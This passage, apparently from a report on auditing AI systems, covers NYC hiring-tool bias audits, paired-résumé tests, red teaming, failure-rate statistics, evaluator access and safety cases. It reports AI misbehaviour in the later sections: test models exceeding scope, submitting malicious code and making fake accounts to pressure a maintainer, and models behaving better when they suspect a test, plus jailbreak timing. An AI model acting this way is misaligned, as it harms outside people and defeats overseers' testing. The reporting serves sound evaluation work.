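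Platforms usually measure harm by counting how many posts are viewed, reported or removed, but a generative system can harm someone with an image or answer that only one user sees. Journalists could count what Grok's account posted publicly, but they had no similar count of the images people made privately in the app. Nearly everything on ChatGPT is private. The DSA lets approved researchers request internal data, while other researchers can get only publicly accessible data. Approved access will therefore matter much more for chatbots. Before launch, the company should also test whether people can use its system to cause harm. For example, it could send the image editor several hundred requests to undress consenting adult volunteers in photos and record how many succeed.

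A yearly report is too slow for a feature whose use can grow fourteenfold in nine days. Companies should list in advance which new abilities require an assessment before release and which changes in use will make them pause a feature. Editing photographs of real people should be high on the first list. Grok's total output would have been an adequate warning, even if nobody at X had looked at the pictures.

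## Auditing outcomes for discrimination

New York City prescribes how to calculate bias in hiring software, whereas companies covered by the Digital Services Act largely decide how to measure a risk themselves. The city's Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to screen applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but need not offer them another way to apply.

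### The calculation

The legal text and official guidance for New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) define two measures. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median for all applicants. The auditor compares groups separately by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women.

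The ratio comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidance on employment tests. Under this rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. New York borrowed the ratio but set no pass mark, so Local Law 144 allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 to publish the result and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, so applicants may have to sue for themselves.

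The city's own worked example shows how little a single ratio can mean. It has 2,571 applicants and 23 ratios, and only one ratio is below 0.8. That ratio, 0.789, is for Native American or Alaska Native women, 7 of whom advanced out of 17. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also have left this group out, because the rule allows auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

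### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor must report the number of these applicants and leave them out of the calculation, and the city does not allow auditors to infer the missing answers with software. If, in the example of 100 men and 100 women, another 60 people did not state their sex and 20 of them advanced, the auditor would report the 60 and calculate the results from the other 200.

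| Assumption about the 60 | Women who advance | Men who advance | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 42 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.84 |
| 30 women and 30 men, with 10 of each advancing | 52 of 130 | 60 of 130 | 0.87 |
| All men | 42 of 100 | 70 of 160 | 0.96 |
| All women | 62 of 160 | 50 of 100 | 0.775 |
| The 20 who advance are men, the other 40 women | 42 of 140 | 70 of 120 | 0.51 |

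If all 60 were women, the ratio would fall below the 0.8 line. This bounding case shows how far the missing answers could move the result, but it is not an estimate of what happened. The last row is more extreme.

A reader of a published audit usually cannot fill in this table, because the employer has to disclose only how many people are unknown, not how many of them advanced. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, therefore used wider bounds. If *x* people are unknown and all of them belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies between these limits:

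selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

In the example, the women's rate is between 42/160 and 102/160. With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.525 to 1.275. If we know that 20 of the 60 advanced, the ratio is 0.775. Employers already have this count, and Gerchick and colleagues sensibly recommend that auditors publish it.

Researchers collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had supplied it. Where the researchers could calculate bounds, 70% of the impact ratios might have been below 0.8. That figure assumes, for each group in turn, that all applicants with missing data belonged to that group, which cannot be true of every group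 at once. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share was 28%. The missing data therefore matter even under the milder assumption, but neither figure shows how many tools discriminate.

### Which tools count

The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit, but one that weights all three equally does not. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders cannot see the weights. The required calculations leave out age and disability, and the law does not cover software that searches for possible candidates before they apply.

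This makes it hard to tell how many employers are breaking the law. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The other employers may have had no such tool, decided that theirs fell outside the definition, sent notices by email, hidden the audit on an obscure web page, or ignored the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Some employers also stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), and they too would have had no audit to post.

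An employer with bad audit results has a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones would.

In that sample, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation shows why an auditor should not treat one low ratio among dozens as proof of bias, or a high average as proof of fairness.

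The definition fits generative AI even worse. It requires a "simplified output", such as a score, category, ranking or recommendation. A language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, ending with "worth interviewing", seems to produce a recommendation. If the employer deletes those two words, the tool may fall outside the law, although the rest of the paragraph could still determine who gets an interview.

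### What auditors measured

An auditor may use invented "test data" if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, but the city has not defined what counts as statistically significant. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of reports used real data and 16% used test data; they could not tell which the rest used. In one case the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so that audit could not show anything about the tool. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

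Real data can also mislead. The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers and different kinds of job, so a bank's audit may rely largely on data about applicants to an airline. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools made by one vendor, HireVue. That can be legal, but readers could seldom tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it.

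When a tool gives scores, an auditor should calculate the impact ratio at the employer's actual cut-off, because the ratio at the median is often misleading. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio there is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Some auditors also seem to have miscalculated impact ratios. The city's definition always compares groups with the best-performing one, so no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Most of these arose because auditors interpreted differently which groups to include in the comparison.

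### Finding and reading the results

Employers post the audits on their own websites, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public register. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the documents. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old audit was no longer public unless somebody had saved a copy. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to a report for 2024, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

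Published audits also left out basic facts. In 62% of them, the researchers could not identify the job. In 86%, they could not identify the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. Without a version number, they could not tell whether a better ratio in 2024 meant the tool had improved.

The law sets no pass mark, which leaves room for companies to decide for themselves what counts as passing, and some drew sweeping conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

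### Enforcement before and after the Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that helpline staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

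DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these potential violations, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so they are among the more cooperative ones, and the review cannot show how many employers should have published an audit but did not.

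DCWP staff judged possible violations without using the agency's formal investigation workbook or asking the city's technology office for help, though both were available. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempts it. The Comptroller's reading looks stronger, because the provision letting the city go to court does not list a complaint as a condition.

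DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, use technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect more structured enforcement, but because of these refusals, an employer that posts nothing is fairly safe from enforcement unless somebody complains.

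DCWP has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff, a new data analysis division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The rule appears unchanged. In July 2026, DCWP's web page for it, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed the July 2023 version as the adopted rule.

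### Testing a language model with paired applications

An audit that counts real outcomes cannot separate the effect of the tool from differences between the applicants. Economists deal with this problem by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the name. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than the same résumés with typically Black names. The method suits language models even better, because an auditor can send a model thousands of applications without wasting a recruiter's time.

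Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which applicants a recruiter should see. An auditor takes 200 résumés, many of them borderline, because a name is unlikely to change the result for an outstanding or hopeless candidate. The auditor submits each résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| Result for the two versions | Number of résumés |
|---|---|
| Both advance | 90 |
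| Neither advances | 80 |
| Only the man's version advances | 20 |
| Only the woman's version advances | 10 |

The men's versions advance 110 times (55%) and the women's 100 times (50%), an impact ratio of 0.91. That is above four-fifths, but this threshold is the wrong standard here because it leaves some room for real differences between groups of applicants. This test has no such differences, so if the five-point gap is not due to chance, the names caused it.

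The auditor's next job is to rule out chance. The name changed the result for 30 résumés, and they split 20 to 10. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so the auditor should test more résumés before accusing anyone. (Rare failures need far larger samples.)

A language model may also give different answers to the same request, so the auditor can submit each version of a résumé ten times and record how often it advances. The sample is still 200 résumés, not 2,000. The test should use the employer's real instructions and job advertisement, along with several rewordings. It should also use many names for each group, because a single name may suggest class or age as well as sex or race. A university, a women's sports club or a graduation year can also signal an applicant's group, so the auditor should make other pairs that differ in one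 of these details.

Paired tests also miss some disparities. A model that marks applicants down for career breaks may treat Maria and Mario identically when their résumés match, yet reject more women because more women have taken breaks. Only a count of outcomes among real applicants would reveal this disparity, so an employer needs both kinds of test.

### Experiments that disagree

Experiments on language models in hiring disagree even on which groups the models favour. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that turn text into numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The study used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%.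 These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had chat models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women received higher scores than similarly qualified men, while Black men received lower ones. At a given cut-off score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Differences this small would pass the four-fifths test in most cases, but they could still keep many people from getting a job if thousands of employers used the same model.

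The way an employer asks a model to assess candidates can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a man's and a woman's CV for jobs in 70 professions, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time. When they rated one CV at a time, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible. Most models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so an auditor who always put the man first could have mistaken the effect of the order for bias against women.

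Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models screening job candidates could appear fair until the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but did not remove this gap.

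The studies probably disagree partly because Wilson and Caliskan tested ranking software and the others tested chat models. All four studies used models that developers have since replaced. An employer needs to test its own model with its own prompt, and test again after either changes. It should not assume that its tool behaves as in the study it likes best, or correct for a bias it has not measured.

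### Prose, and the person who reads it

When a model writes a summary instead of a score, the auditor has to turn the text into something countable. One way is to remove names and pronouns from the summaries, ask recruiters which candidates they would interview, and compare their answers for the two summaries of each résumé. Another is to decide in advance what to look for, such as an omitted qualification or an unsupported doubt about commitment, and have two people mark every summary without knowing which version of the résumé it came from. A second language model could do the marking more cheaply, but it may share the first model's bias, so people should check a sample of its marks.

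The European city can test its benefits chatbot in the same way, by sending one question about housing support under both Somali and local names. Caseworkers would then record whether each answer gives the deadline, lists the necessary documents and encourages an entitled person to apply.

People may follow a biased AI's hiring recommendations even when they make the final decision, which employers often cite as a safeguard. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without the AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Professional recruiters may resist more, since the participants were not deciding about real jobs. But the experiment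 undermines the assumption in Local Law 144 that a tool matters only if the employer formally gives its output the most weight.

An employer can test how a model's output affects its own recruiters by giving them the same résumés, showing or withholding the output at random, and comparing whom they choose. If the gap in selection rates between demographic groups is wider when recruiters see the output, human review has not removed the model's bias, regardless of how much weight the hiring policy gives the tool.

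## Testing a model by sampling and by attack

An employer can count how many women a hiring tool rejects. The city's benefits chatbot is harder to test because residents can ask anything and the model writes a new answer each time. Testers can send the chatbot a sample of ordinary questions and count the bad answers to estimate how often residents will get one. They can also attack it, as red teams do. If an attack succeeds, they know a determined person could do the same, but they learn little if it fails.

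### How a penetration test runs

Testing by attack comes from computer security, where companies hire people to break into their systems. Before a penetration test, the client and the testers agree which machines the testers may attack and on which dates, which methods are off limits, and whom to phone if something breaks. The testers need signed permission because breaking into a computer without it is usually a crime. They look for weaknesses and exploit some of them to see how far a real intruder could get.

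The testers describe each finding in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and rank it by severity. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale from 0 to 10 on which 9 or more is critical. A weakness scores higher if, for instance, an attacker can exploit it over the internet without a password. The client repairs the worst weaknesses first, and the testers then repeat their attacks to check whether the repairs work. In British government, an IT health check like the one on GOV.UK Chat consists mainly of such a test.

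The city also needs an ordinary penetration test, since its chatbot runs on ordinary servers and databases. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop where Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities McIlvenny had seen in AI systems. This is one specialist's impression, but it is a good reason to order the penetration test before paying for more specialised tests.

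### What red teams borrowed and what they lack

Red teams that test AI models have copied penetration testing's use of hired attackers, written findings, and a cycle of repair and retest, but other parts of a penetration test are harder to copy.

| Step | Penetration test | Red teaming of a generative system | What the city can put in its contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The owner of the machines signs | The city, the software firm and the model developer each own a part | Written consent from all three |
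| Severity | A widely used public scale | No scale with similar acceptance | A scale that the city fixes before testing |
| Repair | Programmers correct the code | New filters or training often make a failure rarer without ruling it out | A maximum rate for each type of failure |
| Retest | Testers repeat the attack | Testers repeat it many times, in new wordings | The number of repeats and rewordings |
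| End | Agreed dates and a list of machines | No agreed point at which to stop | Hours of work, and a condition for adding more |

Without a shared severity scale, one red team may call an answer "critical" while another calls it "minor". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare. The city could rank findings by how much they harm the resident, how often repeated attempts succeed, and how much skill the attempts require. If, in 12 of 20 attempts, a plainly worded question leads the chatbot to wrongly tell a carer that she cannot claim, that finding should rank far above an insult that an expert extracted once in 200 attempts.

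It is also hard to know when to stop testing. If a red team finds nothing on its last day, there may be no weaknesses left to find, or the testers may have run out of ideas. The city could order 80 hours of testing, plus another 20 whenever the most recent 20 hours reveal a serious new type of failure. Without a written rule, the software firm can stop testing as soon as the results look good.

Testing a system that can act on its own requires limits on what the system can reach, as well as rules for the testers. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people unconnected with the tests. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it routinely did at the time. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An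 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports no real-world harm and has since strengthened its test environment. If the city's chatbot can submit forms or send emails, its testers should use dummy accounts on a closed network, so that a model that ignores its instructions cannot reach anyone.

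The results also depend on who does the testing. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 45 ordinary users tools for comparing and discussing pictures, and asked them to spend three weeks looking for harmful results from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Ten people who work on generative AI in industry found the users' reports useful, although the study does not show that any company changed a product. In a preliminary study of 11 users, most did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to. The city should therefore put some claimants on its red team and ask them to start from their own circumstances.

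### Bug bounties and legal protection

In a bug bounty, a company publishes a list of systems that anyone may test and pays for each new weakness reported, usually more for severe ones. Twitter adapted the idea in 2021, when it invited the public to find harmful biases in the software that cropped users' pictures. Bounties attract people with ideas that a hired team may not have. A company cannot calculate a failure rate from the reports, however, because nobody knows how many people looked and found nothing. People also look for the problems that earn a reward, so a bounty for security holes will bring in few reports of bad advice to carers.

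Researchers who test a system without an invitation take a legal risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to use the main federal hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. But checking a chatbot for racial bias or toxic answers may not count as security research. At the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, called for laws that explicitly protect such tests. Geiger added that examples of researchers being deterred would help win this protection, which suggests that advocates had too few. Even if prosecutors don't bring charges, a company can close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms of use.

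Brundage and colleagues want legislators and developers to create "safe harbors" that protect people who test models in good faith, provided the testers follow established practices. This condition is sensible, because someone who copies real claimants' conversations should not escape liability by calling it research.

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, who had worked as a penetration tester before studying AI models, told the workshop that penetration testing has rules on whom to inform and when, whereas disclosure of AI flaws was ad hoc. A flaw in a general-purpose model can affect every company that builds on it, so informing only the developer may leave those companies exposed. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a scheme for "coordinated flaw disclosures", which includes a procedure for settling disputes about whether something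 is a flaw. Software security seldom needs such a procedure, but reasonable people may well disagree about whether a curt answer to a disabled resident is a flaw.

The city can publish an address for reports, the kinds of tests it allows, a deadline for its replies and a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. It cannot give anyone permission to attack the model developer's servers, and it should make that clear.

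### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose testers send the chatbot 3,000 ordinary questions and find no dangerous answers. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

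The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If the trials also represent real use, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
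| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The same 0.1% would mean one failure every two days for a city with 500 conversations a day. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Large samples take a long time to mark. At one answer a minute, caseworkers need 50 hours to mark 3,000 answers and 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of one person's work, to mark three million. If a second model marks the answers instead and catches only three-quarters of the failures, 3,000 trials in which it finds none support an upper bound of 0.13% on the failure rate.

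The trials are seldom independent, because testers like to write one question and vary it. Suppose the 3,000 questions are 60 family situations, each in 50 wordings. If all the wordings of a situation always succeed or fail together, the testers have really run 60 trials, and the bound is about 5%. In practice the wordings behave only partly alike. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the following formula:

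effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of wordings per situation, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.2, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 278 independent ones, and the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the original figure. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, so they have to use a value from milder and more common errors, such as missing links. It is easier to write more situations and fewer wordings of each.

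Representative samples are just as hard to get. Staff write tidy test questions during office hours, while residents may write in Somali at midnight, paste in half a letter from the housing office, or return to the same problem over 30 messages. Their questions may also change from one month to the next as new rules are introduced.

The choice of sample can change a failure rate enormously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training, that found four cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, or one in 120 million. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests from a single partner, which had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access found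 three of these incidents, or one in 47,000. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, the model overstepped in about one run in five. None of these figures is the model's "true" failure rate, and the city needs the rate for its own residents, filters and instructions.

### Why attackers make averages misleading

Most residents stop asking once they get a good answer, but an attacker who gets a refusal tries again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that looks reassuring for ordinary questions is therefore too high to protect against a patient attacker. Attackers also share methods, which can quickly raise the chance that each attempt succeeds.

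For this reason, some red teams measure the work needed to break a system. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described how long AISI's red team took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

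An attack that takes several hours will put off a bored teenager, but not a criminal group. The time also depends on the testers' skill, so a city comparing two suppliers should have the same team attack both. The city should assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit the damage by not giving the chatbot access to other residents' records.

### What different kinds of access reveal

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What the auditor will probably miss |
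|---|---|---|
| Public access, as any customer has | How the finished system answers chosen questions | Which layer caused a failure, and how unreleased versions behave |
| The model's interior, including its parameters, its internal activity and versions without filters | Whether a dangerous ability lies behind the filters, and what happens inside the model before it answers | Who knew about a fault and what they did about it |
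| Documents and staff interviews | Which tests the company ran but did not publish, and why managers decided as they did | Faults that nobody at the company has noticed |

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor who wants to know whether the model developer ignored a warning, for example, must talk to its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, went further, telling Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, so an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with nothing.

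Two reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, show that this is an exaggeration. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as "relatively lightweight". A reader can learn from it whether Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but not whether the underlying facts are right. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also had a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. They could therefore challenge particular claims, though they still depended on Anthropic for the answers.

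In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the following month. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Although METR saw more evidence than before, readers had to rely more on its judgment. METR did list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

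The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and the nature of their access. The city should look for all three before it relies on an outside report about its model supplier.

The timing of an auditor's access can matter as much as its extent. Outside testers often used to receive only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo is moving into embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the argument, but models that a company uses only internally raise the same problem.

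Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out material deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice at the first level. METR's new access seems closer to the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

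### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that questions about pathogens may test general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. If the city drew 200 questions from its published benefit rules and the chatbot answered 195 correctly, that would show that the chatbot can repeat the rules, but not that it can apply them to a mother whose partner sometimes stays over.

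Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can misrepresent how the agents behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Models often write down what they think a test is for, and the difference between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed wrong.

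When the researchers then told a model that it was in a test, its success rate did not change significantly. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction. The tests had therefore partly measured whether a model understood what the testers wanted. An auditor who relied on the scores alone would have underestimated how safely these models behaved in use.

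Tests can make a model look better behaved than it is, as well as worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling models that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But together with OpenAI's results, it means that auditors cannot apply a standard correction to test scores, because even the direction of the error may change from one model to the next.

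AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use unless other evidence supports it.

Real use is one source of such evidence. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit lab Transluce, objects that random samples of real conversations do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and the city can do both kinds of checking. Before launch, it has only its tests and its red team. After launch, caseworkers can mark 300 test answers and 300 real ones each month, with personal details removed and without knowing which are which. If 4% of the test answers and 10% of the real ones are wrong, the difference is unlikely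 to be due to chance, and the city should replace its test questions with ones that residents have asked.

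## Arguing that a model is safe enough to release

After testing its benefits chatbot, the city still has to decide whether to launch it. Engineers who run nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft use test results to make such decisions by writing a safety case. This is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### How a safety case works

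According to Zotov's *Safety Cases* (2021), the idea of a safety case came from an inquiry into safety at work, which concluded that following the regulations was not enough. A regulator cannot foresee every way an oil platform might catch fire, so the operator has to identify the dangers at its own site and show how it controls them. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. British nuclear and rail operators have had to write them too.

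The CAA's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010), from Britain's civil aviation regulator, sets out seven steps for arguing that a system is safe. The writer describes the system, lists what could go wrong, estimates how severe and how likely each hazard is, evaluates the risk, chooses safeguards, and then makes the argument. Its main claim might be that an aircraft is safe enough to fly in icy weather. The writer splits this into smaller claims until test results, calculations or records can support each one, and writes down every assumption. A reviewer then challenges the argument by looking for missing hazards, evidence that does not support its claim, and assumptions that are no longer true.

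The author also has to define "safe enough". Some industries have set numerical limits on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that a hazardous site may impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as low enough to need little further work. Between those figures, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

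### A safety case for the benefits chatbot

Suppose 10,000 eligible residents ask the city's chatbot for an estimate each year, and a caseworker checks every "no". The city could defend the claim that at most 25 of these residents will lose a payment because of the chatbot. It would like to claim that none will, but a single wrong answer could refute that.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | How a reviewer might attack it |
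|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot wrongly refuses at most 2% of eligible residents | Its answers on past cases with known outcomes | Residents describe their households as fully as the files do | Rewrite the cases in residents' own words |
| Caseworkers overturn at least nine in ten wrong refusals | Their verdicts on cases with planted errors | They have time to look beyond the chatbot's answer | Plant the errors on a busy Monday |
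| Nearly all residents wait for the caseworker | Phone interviews after a refusal | The screen makes clear that the answer is provisional | Look for people who closed the page and never returned |
| The chatbot uses the current rules | A dated log of changes | The city tells the software firm about new rules in time | Ask about a rule that changed last week |

If the first two claims hold, the chatbot wrongly refuses 200 people and caseworkers miss 20 of them. That leaves room for five more losses from the other two rows.

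The caseworkers' check is the weakest part of the argument. It is less independent than it looks, because a resident whose partner "sometimes stays over" may confuse the caseworker as well as the chatbot, and the caseworker has already seen the chatbot's refusal. Caseworkers may defer to it, as people did to a biased AI in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. If caseworkers overturn only half the wrong refusals, 100 residents lose money, four times the limit. The city can test the check by planting 100 wrong refusals. If caseworkers miss five, the city can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of errors like those.

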